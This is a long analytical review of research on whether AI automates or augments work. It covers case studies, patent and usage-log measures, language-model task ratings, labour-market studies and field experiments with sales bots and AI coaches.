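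The other example is Symrise, a large fragrance company, whose system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients. The company's master perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. According to Raisch and Krakowski, after two years the model was good enough to automate generating ideas. It now takes a customer's requirements and searches for new formulas faster and more widely than a person could.

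The change can also reverse. If the bank starts to need people with advanced data-science skills, its records are of little use for predicting who will succeed, because few past employees had those skills. Managers then have to work with the system again until it has adapted.

### How automating one task changes the work around it

Raisch and Krakowski also argue that automating one task at Symrise led to augmentation in the tasks before and after it. Perfumers now have to enter the customer's objectives and constraints before the machine can generate formulas, and they often adjust those inputs after seeing the results. They then choose a formula by smell, experience and intuition, and use the machine to try different doses of its ingredients, sometimes through hundreds of rounds.

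Similarly, the bank's managers set the criteria beforehand and choose from the candidates the machine puts forward, partly because the bank has no data on qualities such as how well someone would fit in.

Raisch and Krakowski call this two-way dependence a paradox. Augmentation can make automation possible, and automation can create a need for augmentation, so a company that commits to only one runs into problems. If it only automates, its staff forget how to do the work and it loses the people who could redesign the process. If it only augments, it spends heavily on projects that often fail, and managers may then spend more to justify what they have already spent. Raisch and Krakowski draw these risks from earlier research on automation and on failing investments. They did not observe either problem in companies.

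They recommend using both automation and augmentation and keeping people responsible for the whole process. At the Swiss bank UBS, for example, software took over reading and executing clients' requests for fund transfers. Each request had taken a banker 45 minutes, and the bankers used the time saved to develop trading strategies with a different AI tool.

Raisch and Krakowski also predicted that companies would not fully automate complex managerial processes in the foreseeable future. They argued that machines cannot set their own objectives or take responsibility, and that somebody has to choose among options that each ignore some real constraint. Machines also lack human senses and social skills, and can perform only the task they have been trained for. The last claim is now the least accurate, because a present-day language model can draft a quote, write the covering email and summarise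 the customer's complaints without separate training for each. The claim about responsibility is still more convincing, because a company can require a person to answer for a price however good its software becomes.

### How much the two cases can support

The cases show that the sequence is plausible, but not how often it happens. Raisch and Krakowski chose them as illustrations and relied mainly on one press article for each. They did not compare these cases with companies where augmentation lasted, or where the project ended before the model was good enough. A support agent therefore cannot judge from these two successes whether a drafting tool is likely to become a replacement.

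It is also unclear how much either company had automated. A year after the article about JP Morgan Chase appeared, Irrera (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase tests neuroscience-based video games to recruit interns*, reported that the bank was still piloting games that compared applicants' attention, memory and altruism with those of its successful employees. The bank said that the games would be only one step in selection. Raisch and Krakowski name no supplier, so this may be a different system. If it is the same one, they described the automation as more complete than it was.

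Symrise contradicts them directly, writing in *The most inspiring perfumers combined with the most powerful AI fragrance tool* that it chose to augment perfumers' creativity "rather than focusing on efficiency and automating tasks". A company history, Symrise (2025), describes the AI tool, Philyra, as a "sparring partner" for perfumers and not a replacement.

Companies have reasons to prefer the word "augment", so Symrise's description does not settle the matter. Its marketing is also inconsistent. It advertises two Brazilian perfumes from 2019 as the first "100% AI generated" fragrances, but on the same page credits the perfumer Dave Apel with directing the creation of one and choosing which version to use.

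The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define the task. The machine produces a candidate perfume formula alone, in about a minute according to an IBM researcher quoted in Glossy's *Artificial intelligence is set to revolutionize the fragrance industry*, but a person and a machine create the perfume together.

But perfumers still seem to generate some of the ideas themselves, which is the task Raisch and Krakowski say the company automated. According to Personal Care Insights' *Dawn of AI perfumery*, they can turn to Philyra at any stage, and either add a few of its suggestions to their own formula or use the machine's formula. The task is probably better described as partly automated. The case is therefore stronger evidence that machines and perfumers affect each other's work than that augmentation turned into automation.

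Raisch and Krakowski report that Unilever automated the first assessment of applicants, left the final choice to managers, and saved 70,000 person-days of work and £1 million a year. That is about £14 for each day saved, far less than a recruiter costs per day, so the two figures probably cover different periods or count different things.

### Who supports whom

In most of these examples the machine helps a person, but a person can also help the machine. A "human in the loop" is a person with a continuing part in a process that a machine largely carries out, for instance by checking its output or supplying corrections.

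Tom Grønsund and Margunn Aanestad described how such roles arise in *Augmenting the Algorithm* (2020), a two-year case study of a company in the international shipping trade. The company introduced an algorithm to do data analysis and prediction that people had previously done. People stayed in the process and took on the work of auditing the algorithm's output and altering the algorithm when it fell short. The title refers to this work, reversing the usual idea of machines augmenting people.

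An economist might describe the same events as automation followed by new tasks. Grønsund and Aanestad explain how the new work arose, which the economists cannot do from their estimates. But they studied only one company, so their findings cannot be used to predict how much new work to expect elsewhere.

Mike Teodorescu and colleagues proposed four types of augmentation in a 2021 article on fairness in machine learning. The types depend on whether the machine or a person makes the decision, and on how hard it is to make that decision fairly.

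- **Reactive oversight.** The program sets the discounts and fairness is fairly simple to judge. Staff step in when a problem appears, such as two identical customers who received different prices.
- **Proactive oversight.** The program sets the discounts but fairness is hard to judge, so staff look for problems before customers complain. They might check whether small firms in poorer districts pay more.
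- **Informed reliance.** The salesperson sets the discount with the program's advice, and needs to understand the tool well enough to know when to trust it.
- **Supervised reliance.** The salesperson decides, but fairness is hard to judge, so the company also supervises how salespeople use the advice.

Teodorescu and colleagues call both kinds of oversight augmentation, even though the machine makes the decision. Under the stricter definition, which requires a person to perform the task or decide its outcome, both are supervised automation. A company using the broader definition could truthfully report that it only augments its salespeople, even if none of them set a price that year.

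### Dividing a set of tasks

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, a paper in *Management Science*, examines how an organisation with limited staff time should divide judgement tasks. The best division between automation and augmentation depends on two kinds of complementarity, meaning ways people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses.

Between-task complementarity exists when AI is relatively good at some tasks and people are relatively good at others. It favours automation, because the organisation can give AI the tasks that suit it and move staff to the rest. Within-task complementarity exists when a person and AI together do a task better than either would alone, and it favours augmentation.

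In this invented example of how the two interact, the software company has 300 quotes to price, 100 of each kind. The table shows how many each arrangement would price correctly.

| Kind of quote | Software alone | Salesperson alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Customised | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Unusual | 50 | 85 | 80 |

Suppose the salespeople have time for 200 quotes, and a quote takes them equally long with or without the software. Compared with the software alone, they can get at most 2 more standard quotes right, 10 more customised ones and 35 more unusual ones. The company should therefore automate the standard quotes, have salespeople price the customised ones with the software's help, and have them price the unusual ones without it, since it misleads them there. It would get 270 quotes right, compared with 225 if the software priced them all.

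The software handles the standard quotes even though salespeople are slightly better at them. If the salespeople had time for only 100 quotes, the company should automate the customised ones too, although augmentation would produce better prices. How much to automate depends on who does each task best and on what else the staff could be doing.

The *Management Science* paper tested its model with data from an experiment in which people classified images with and without AI. As in the example, the best division was for AI to classify the relatively easy images alone, for people to classify the relatively hard ones alone, and for people to classify the rest with AI's help, where the two performed about equally well.

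To apply this result, a company has to know in advance how well each arrangement would do on each task. This is harder in sales than in an experiment where the right answer for every image is known, because a sales manager may never learn whether a lower price would have won the customer. Companies therefore need field tests, such as a retail experiment that compared three arrangements for forecasting, to measure the performance that the model takes as given.

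### The two disciplines' tests

The two literatures can classify the same case differently, partly because management researchers' definitions of augmentation often include people who only supervise.

| | Economists | Information systems and management researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the machine taken over a task, or made workers more productive at tasks they keep? | How do people and machines share the work, and who decides, checks and corrects? |
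| Typical evidence | Wages, employment and labour's share of income | Case studies, experiments and observation of the work |
| Software sets every discount, and staff monitor the results and correct the model | Automation of pricing; monitoring may count as a new task | Augmentation, if the definition includes oversight |

Both classifications are reasonable. Salespeople can see from the economists' version that the company may need fewer of them, and a customer who wants to challenge a price can see from the other version who could catch a bad one. But readers can draw the wrong conclusion if they interpret a finding from one literature using the other's definition. For instance, a survey in which companies report mostly augmentation is weak evidence that workers have kept their tasks.

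### Whether to drop the distinction

Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan of the MIT Sloan School of Management want business leaders to stop asking which tasks to automate and which to augment. In *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, which MIT Sloan published in October 2026, they write that the debate made sense when AI mainly helped employees with individual tasks. Companies have since begun to deploy agents, AI systems that can carry out whole workflows, and people increasingly supervise them.

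An agent at the software company might find a potential customer, answer questions, price the quote, negotiate and prepare the contract. Labelling each task on the old list would then miss the chance to redesign the sequence. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan want leaders to pick a few valuable workflows and use the productivity gains to develop new products, markets and jobs, not just to cut costs.

Raisch and Krakowski's argument supports part of this. If automating one task changes neighbouring tasks, a manager who considers each task separately will misjudge some of them. The emphasis on growth also makes economic sense, because a company that sells much more may keep its staff even when each sale takes less labour.

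However, knowing whether a company grows does not tell us who makes its decisions, because it can expand quickly with an agent that sets prices alone or with one that asks a salesperson first. The difference matters to the salesperson and to whoever has to explain an unlawful discount. An agent may also act alone in some steps of a workflow and stop for a person in others.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the sales workflow, an operator would direct the agent at each step, and a collaborator would work on the quote alongside it. A consultant would answer the agent's questions about the customer, an approver would authorise important steps such as sending the contract, and an observer would only watch the agent but could stop it.

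Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, draws the same distinction but finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A salesperson therefore cannot infer from a high score on such a benchmark how much of the job the company will leave to people.

Even a carefully chosen role can become a formality as the volume of work grows. An approver who checks 200 contracts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If the agent starts to produce 2,000 a day, the approver has less than 13 seconds per contract, and the company has automated most of the decision even though the approver's job title is the same.

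## How do researchers count automation and augmentation?

To compare how common automation and augmentation are, researchers have to define each term by something they can observe in thousands or millions of cases. They have used patents, logs of conversations with AI systems, task ratings, worker surveys and industry statistics, and "augmentation" means something different in each.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What counts as augmentation |
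|---|---|---|
| Patents | The texts of inventions and job descriptions | The invention resembles what an occupation produces |
| Usage logs | Conversations with an AI system | The user learns from the system, revises work with it or asks it for feedback |
| Task ratings | Written descriptions of tasks | A rater judges that technology would help a person who stays central to the task |
| Workers' preferences | Survey answers | Workers want to stay involved in the task |
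| Industry data | Computer equipment, employment and output | Firms employ more of a group of workers when computers become cheaper |

### Patents

Patents provide the longest record. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) linked US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 to the occupations they were likely to affect. They define an augmentation innovation as one that improves or extends what an occupation produces, and an automation innovation as one that substitutes for the labour used to produce it. To tell the two apart, they compared each patent with two descriptions of the same occupation.

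The description of outputs came from a Census Bureau index of the job titles people write on their census forms. Each edition lists about 30,000 titles. A title such as "Technician, fingernail" indicates what the worker provides. The description of inputs came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook of the tasks workers perform.

Autor (2026), in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)*, sets out the matching procedure. The researchers reduce each text to its nouns and verbs and turn every word into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. They then average the vectors in each text, giving more weight to distinctive words. The similarity between a patent with vector *p* and a job description with vector *d* is the cosine of the angle between them:

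$$\text{similarity} = \frac{p \cdot d}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

They keep the most similar 15% of pairs and count the patents that match each occupation. A patent can count as augmentation, automation, both or neither.

A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, counts as augmentation because it matched the job titles of personal-appearance workers. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation because it matched the tasks of mail handlers. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat also counts as automation, because it matched the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. But the coat removes the need for somebody to clean it, which is different from a machine doing the cleaning in a person's place.

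Autor and colleagues use new job titles as a sign of new work. When they included augmentation and automation patents in the same analysis, 10% more augmentation patents were associated with about 2% more new titles, while automation patents had no clear relationship with new titles. This is a demanding test because the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent. New titles also matter for overall employment, since about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940.

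Employment grew faster in occupations with more augmentation patents and more slowly in those with more automation patents. The table below converts the coefficients in Autor's slides into the effect of having twice as many matched patents, in percentage points of employment growth per decade.

| Estimate | Twice as many augmentation patents | Twice as many automation patents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, 1940–2018 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
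| Prediction from earlier breakthroughs, 1940–2018 | +3.0 | −2.8 |
| Direct comparison, 1940–1980 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| Direct comparison, 1980–2018 | +0.9 | −2.7 |

The second row addresses the possibility that growth in an occupation attracts inventors, rather than patents causing the growth. The researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and related only the predicted part to employment. This supports a causal interpretation if the old breakthroughs affected employment only through the later patents.

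The last two rows suggest that automation has become more damaging to employment since 1980 and that augmentation has not become more helpful. Autor and colleagues caution against a definite conclusion because their counts are better at ranking occupations than at measuring how much technology each one received. A doubling of the count in one period may therefore not represent the same increase in technology as a doubling in the other.

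The patent measure can also count tools that help workers as automation. A patent for software that drafts replies to billing questions would probably be counted this way, because it would match the list of tasks that support agents perform. Yet the drafting tool in *Generative AI at Work* is a standard example of augmentation. The patent measure finds augmentation mainly in new products and services, so its employment results are weak evidence that helping people with their existing tasks creates jobs.

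### Usage logs

Researchers can use logs to see what people ask an AI system to do. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, publishes reports on how Claude is used, called the Economic Index. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported on a million conversations from its consumer chat service and a million records from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude assigned each conversation and record to a mode of use, and Anthropic sorts the modes into two groups, automation and augmentation.

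| Mode | What happens | Anthropic's group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on a task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
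| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

A conversation counts as directive if a support agent pastes in a complaint and asks Claude to write a reply. It counts as learning if the agent asks why double charges happen, and as validation if the agent writes the reply and asks Claude to check it.

In the chat service, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025 but had fallen behind again by November.

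| Share of chat conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive use, included in automation | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Automation was much more common in the API, where it made up three-quarters of records in November 2025. Directive use alone made up 64%.

Some of the shift may come from a change in measurement, because Anthropic labeled the November conversations with a newer version of Claude than it had used in August. Anthropic says that changing the model usually has a modest effect, but the shift was itself only four or five percentage points. Anthropic also suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate more.

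These shares also include conversations that had nothing to do with work. Only 46% of the chat conversations in November were for work, and the rest were for coursework or personal use. A student's request for an explanation of photosynthesis, for example, counts as augmentation even though it isn't part of anyone's job.

The API figures have a different problem because each record contains only one request and one answer, with no link to earlier exchanges. The records therefore don't show whether anybody revised the answer or even read it. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that automated sales work, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, had at least doubled its share of API traffic between November and February. Companies' software requested those emails, but salespeople might still have rewritten them before sending them.

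The March report also found that augmentation had risen slightly in both chat and the API, while automation had fallen sharply in the API. If so, more API records must have ended up in neither group. One possible reason is the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which splits a job into many small requests. Some of these may be hard to classify on their own.

In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more. These users may have learned that working with Claude gets better results, or people who like to work this way may be more likely to keep using it.

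### How regrouping one mode changes the majority

Whether researchers count feedback loops as automation or augmentation can affect the measured split more than a year of changes in use. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) analysed Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation and 21.3% automation. The paper called this "augmentation in a precise, measurable sense".

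Their augmentation total includes feedback loops (32.5%), which Anthropic counts as automation. Grouping the same data Anthropic's way gives 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation, so the majority changes from augmentation to automation.

Either grouping is defensible. Suppose a programmer asks Claude for some code, runs it, pastes in the error message and repeats this until the code works. This could be called automation because Claude writes all the code, or augmentation because the programmer stays involved and decides when to stop. However, Jadhav and Danve present their result as consistent with Anthropic's original analysis, which they say found a ratio of roughly four to one in favour of augmentation. Anthropic's own figures for January 2025, 56% augmentation and 41% automation, give a ratio of less than 1.5 to one.

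Regrouping doesn't explain the whole difference. Subtracting directive use from automation in Anthropic's chat figures shows that feedback loops made up only 10% to 14% of conversations in 2025. Jadhav and Danve may also have given every task equal weight, so that a rare task counts as much as a common one. But counting feedback loops as augmentation would still change Anthropic's headline figure, raising augmentation in chat from 52% to 65% in November 2025.

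### Autonomy

In January 2026 Anthropic added a separate scale for autonomy, or how much of the decision-making a user leaves to Claude. Claude rates each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because Claude does the whole task, but it involves little autonomy because there is little to decide.

The two measures can rank the same services in opposite orders. API use was far more automated than chat in November 2025, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. For example, a company might have Claude sort thousands of support messages without anyone checking the results, but Claude only has to choose among a few queues for each message. Someone who spends an hour with Claude on a business plan may leave it many more choices.

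In June, Anthropic used the scale to compare Claude Code with its chat service and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference was because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work, and the rest was because they produced different things. When people produced a blog post or article, for example, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

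Among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. This fits Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision. The exact scores are less reliable than the comparisons, because Claude rated its own conversations and Anthropic aimed only for ratings that get the direction of differences right.

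### Ratings by experts and language models

To estimate what technology could do in jobs where few people use it, researchers ask experts or language models to rate written descriptions of tasks, because logs from one company can't show this. Most researchers take the descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks.

For a 2023 index by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had a language model score how far generative AI could perform each task in an occupation. An occupation had "automation potential" if its tasks had high scores that varied little. It had "augmentation potential" if the average score was low but the scores varied widely, because AI could then take over some tasks and leave the others to people. The researchers estimated that 2.3% of the world's jobs had automation potential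 and 13% had augmentation potential.

The ILO's label applies to the job, much like Steven Miller's definition. The 2025 revision instead sorts exposed occupations into four levels of exposure, and it also drew on ratings by workers and experts.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries, taking account of local conditions such as infrastructure and costs. The model first placed each task on a scale of exposure:

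- **Level 0:** technology offers no credible way to reduce the labour that the task needs.
- **Level 1:** technology may help, but does not materially reduce that labour.
- **Level 2:** technology can take over a meaningful share of the task, but people remain central.
- **Level 3:** technology can take over a large share of the task.

Only tasks at levels 2 and 3 could count as substitution, augmentation or both. Under the model's instructions, augmentation must still reduce human labour on a meaningful part of the task. This requirement excludes much of what other researchers call augmentation. For example, if software suggests a kinder reply to an angry customer, and the customer leaves happier after a conversation of the same length, the task stays at level 1.

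The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In every country, more tasks fell under substitution alone than under augmentation alone. However, roughly half of the exposed tasks fell under both, because either outcome was plausible and neither clearly dominated. For these tasks, Garg and colleagues expect the effect on workers to depend on how firms organise the work.

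Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, had another language model rate almost the same list of tasks and found nearly the opposite balance. The model gave each task separate scores out of 100 for how far generative AI could make a person more productive and how far it could replace the person. The average was 48.8 for augmentation and 39.7 for substitution, and only 9% of tasks were classed as pure substitution. The results differ partly because Garg and colleagues also considered robots and ordinary software, and probably also because the two studies treat help that saves no labour differently.

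Language models give fairly repeatable ratings. When Garg and colleagues tried a second model, 95% of its ratings were within one level of the original. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and the two models' ratings matched on whether a task was exposed at all in only 75% of cases. Espinal Maya found a correlation of 0.76 between the augmentation scores that two versions of Claude gave.

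Garg and colleagues acknowledge that models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, and so checked their ratings against outside data. Their ratings for each country predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry ratings in 11 of 12 countries. Adding the country-specific ratings to an existing model improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23. These are useful checks on where firms adopt technology, but they do not test what happens to workers.

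Espinal Maya's augmentation score correlates at 0.86 with an older index of AI exposure that does not distinguish augmentation from substitution. The score may therefore mostly reflect how much of a job is mental work. Espinal Maya also reports that in Colombia's formal economy, workers in augmentable occupations earned a larger premium where AI adoption was higher. But Espinal Maya estimates adoption from average income, education, firm size and the share of formal jobs, not from records of AI use. Income is therefore both part of the adoption measure and the outcome that adoption should explain.

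### What workers say they want

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about which tasks they would hand over to AI. Their five-level Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where AI handles the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task depends on a person throughout. This is the opposite direction to Anthropic's autonomy scale, on which higher numbers mean more AI autonomy.

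Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks they rated, and an equal partnership with AI was the most common preference in 45% of occupations. They often wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. For example, a support agent might happily give up logging cases but want to keep the difficult conversations, even if the software could handle them.

Workers' preferences are a poor guide to which tasks will be automated, because the employer usually decides. They may be more useful for predicting whether workers will follow a machine's suggestions, since people who want to keep a task have a reason to ignore suggestions about it.

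For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected it to take on more of their tasks, yet were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

This doesn't show that automation is good for the workers it affects. The respondents used Claude often, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Many could presumably choose which tasks to delegate. A support agent whose employer had automated the job through the API would be in the survey only if they also used Claude personally.

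### Industry data

Researchers can use industry statistics to infer whether computers replace workers, without observing any tasks. Zhang, Peng and Yao (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence or Intelligence Augmentation?*, studied 60 US industries between 1998 and 2013. They used data on each industry's output, its computers and software, its other capital, and its number of workers at three levels of education. They estimated how firms combine these inputs and how the use of each input changes when the price of another changes.

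They treated computers and a group of workers as substitutes if cheaper computers led firms to employ fewer of those workers for the same output. If firms employed more of them, the two were complements, which Zhang and colleagues equate with augmentation. The sign of one measure, the Allen elasticity, shows which of these applies. Another, the Morishima elasticity, measures how the ratio of workers to computers changes:

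$$M = \frac{\partial \ln(L/C)}{\partial \ln p_C}$$

where *L* is the number of workers in the group, *C* is the amount of computer equipment and software, and *p*<sub>C</sub> is its price.

| Workers' education | Allen elasticity | Morishima elasticity | Relationship with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 1.89 | 0.29 | Substitutes |
| Associate or college degree | 2.87 | 0.21 | Substitutes |
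| Master's degree or higher | −0.96 | −0.39 | Complements |

According to these estimates, a 10% fall in the price of computers lowers the number of workers with an associate or college degree by about 2% and raises the number with a master's degree or higher by about 4%, both relative to the amount of computing. Grouping affects this result, as it does with feedback loops. When Zhang and colleagues put all workers in one group, computers appeared to substitute for labour as a whole.

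Because the method holds output constant, it leaves out any jobs created by growth in output. A tool that made support agents 15% more productive could look like a substitute for them, even though each agent still does the whole job. The data also end in 2013 and cover all computer equipment and software, so they better support the claim that earlier computing affected workers differently depending on their education than the same claim about machine learning.

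### Do the labels predict what happens to workers?

The main objection to counting modes of use is that the counts do not measure effects on labour. A translator who hands Claude one paragraph at a time is automating in Anthropic's sense, but may keep the same job and pay. An analyst who works closely with Claude is augmenting, but augmentation can still reduce the number of jobs. In its June report, Anthropic notes that users took about 1.5 times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of high-wage occupations as in those about low-wage ones, and suggests that this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. That is a reasonable description of the conversations, but it does not show how many people employers will need.

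Classifying conversations as automation or augmentation also doesn't show which tasks a job loses. In its January report, Anthropic calculated what would remain of each occupation without the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose tour planning and keep simpler work such as issuing tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose record-keeping and keep negotiations. Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise implies that wages would tend to fall for travel agents and rise for property managers, regardless of how the conversations divided between automation and augmentation.

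A label can still be useful if it predicts an effect. For example, Autor and colleagues classified patents as automation or augmentation without using employment data, then found that the two groups had opposite relationships with employment. But this result can't be applied to Anthropic's labels, because Anthropic defines both terms differently.

The best-known test of Anthropic's labels is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared employment in different age groups before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They also controlled for anything that affected all the jobs at a firm in the same month, such as a fall in its sales.

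In the first version, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. The figure was 16% in a revision that November. The affected occupations included software developers and customer service representatives. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen then ranked occupations by Anthropic's labels. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, with no similar fall where they mostly used it to augment their work. If this result holds up, the labels contain information about jobs that exposure alone does not.

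Critics have questioned the timing, because US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were already cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The controls remove shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but they don't remove the effect of a firm deciding to stop hiring junior programmers because borrowing has become more expensive. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, so higher interest rates and post-pandemic cutbacks are less likely to explain all of it.

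In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale University's Budget Lab found no such pattern in the government's household survey. Exposure, automation and augmentation showed no sign of a relationship with changes in employment or unemployment. Both findings could be right, because a household survey includes few people aged 22 to 25 in any one occupation and so could miss a fall in employment limited to them.

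The payroll result also depends on how Anthropic grouped the modes. Feedback loops are probably common in programming, where people paste error messages back to Claude, and programming is one of the occupations where young workers' employment fell most. Counting feedback loops as augmentation could move programming down the automation ranking and weaken the result. Repeating the analysis with both groupings would show how much the choice matters.

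## Do salespeople sell more when machine learning helps them?

In most field experiments on salespeople, help from machine learning raised sales. Because these experiments assign the tool at random, they can show whether it makes people better at their jobs, which usage logs and task ratings cannot. The people who gained most varied: at a telemarketing company they were the skilled agents, and at an insurance agency the less experienced ones. At a pharmaceutical company, sales fell by a fifth among staff who received a tool in its standard form.

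### Software finds the customers and people make the sale

*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment at a large telemarketing company whose agents sell credit cards by phone. The agents used to spend most of their time trying to get through, dealing with hang-ups and having very short conversations. This part of the work follows a script, so the researchers gave it to a conversational bot, which found out whether people had any interest in a card and passed on those who did. An agent then answered their questions and tried to persuade them to apply.

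The bot automated lead generation, the search for people who might buy, and did not help agents during the sales talk. This counts as augmentation only if we look at the agent's job as a whole.

Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) summarizes the main results for managers. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers either to teams with the bot or to all-human teams. They divided 40 agents into a top and a bottom skill group and randomly chose which agents worked with the bot. Teams with the bot nearly doubled credit-card conversions, and their agents answered 2.33 times as many questions that the standard training did not cover.

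The researchers treat a successful answer to an untrained question as a sign of creativity. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Kreativ statt repetitiv*, the German edition of their article, explain that they analysed recordings of the calls and calculated

$$\text{creativity rate} = \frac{\text{creative answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The scale on the results chart ends at 0.012, so even the best group gave creative answers to at most about 1.2% of questions.

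The creativity rate can rise because agents get better at answering questions they weren't trained for or because customers ask more of them. In an invented example, agents without the bot hear ten such questions in every thousand and answer four well. Agents with the bot talk only to people with a serious interest, so they hear twenty and answer nine well. The creativity rate has more than doubled, but the share of these questions that agents answer well has risen only from 40% to 45%. Agents told the researchers that the bot brought them more serious and more demanding customers, so an increase in such questions probably accounts for part of the result.

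According to Temple University, the rise in creative answers fully explains the rise in sales. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that sales rose, because the researchers assigned the bot at random but could not assign creative answers at random. Customers who are close to buying may ask more unusual questions. Agents who no longer spend the day talking to people who hang up may have more energy for every part of the call. It would be surprising if one answer in a hundred accounted for so many sales, unless those answers indicate how well the agent handled the rest of the conversation.

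Skilled agents gained more. In the German edition, top sellers with the bot had 2.81 times the weaker group's success rate on untrained questions. Some of that gap may have existed without the bot, so the figure does not measure how much the bot added.

The interviews explain the difference better. The researchers interviewed 28 agents according to Temple University, and all 40 according to the German edition. Skilled agents agreed that their work had become harder, but they used the extra conversations to solve problems and try out new scripts, and their morale rose. Less skilled agents met the same demanding customers without knowing how to persuade them, and felt slower, nervous and demoralised. According to Temple University's *Boosting Employee Creativity With AI* (2025), they also worried about their jobs becoming obsolete. Luo and colleagues call this a "double loss", because these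 agents lacked skill to begin with and then had a bad experience working with the AI.

It is less clear whether the weaker agents sold less. Luo and colleagues write that all groups performed better on sales calls with the bot, but also that the sales data confirmed the weaker agents' complaints that they were less successful. An earlier version of the research, Jia, Luo and colleagues' *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*, may reconcile these statements. It found that the bot increased creativity only when top employees served difficult customers, and increased efficiency only when bottom employees served easy ones. Performance rose in both cases. The weaker agents may therefore have handled easy sales faster without improving at the hard ones.

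The comparison between skill groups also depends on few people. If the researchers divided the 40 agents evenly, each combination of skill and help had about ten agents. One or two unusually gifted or unhappy people could change the results for a group that small, however many customers they called.

Most of the skilled agents wanted the bot to take over more of the unproductive calls, and offered to add their own new scripts to its knowledge. Many of the less skilled wanted it to do no more than it already did. Both groups recognised that AI might eventually replace them. The skilled agents' offer would make this easier, since the software could learn from their scripts how to handle the hard part of the call.

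### When the machine is the coach

An AI coach can also help salespeople between calls by analysing their recorded conversations with customers and giving feedback on how to sell better, which has traditionally been a manager's job. The insurer MetLife, for example, adopted a coach called Cogito for its call-centre staff.

*Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports three randomised experiments at two financial technology companies. In the first, each of 429 agents had either an AI coach or a human one during on-the-job training. Agents in the middle of the sales ranking gained most from having the AI coach instead of a manager, while those at the bottom and the top gained little. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) calls this pattern "an inverted-U shape".

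All 429 agents had a coach, so this experiment compares two kinds of coaching and does not show how coaching compares with none. Bottom-ranked agents may have learned a lot from the software, but not much more than they would have learned from a manager.

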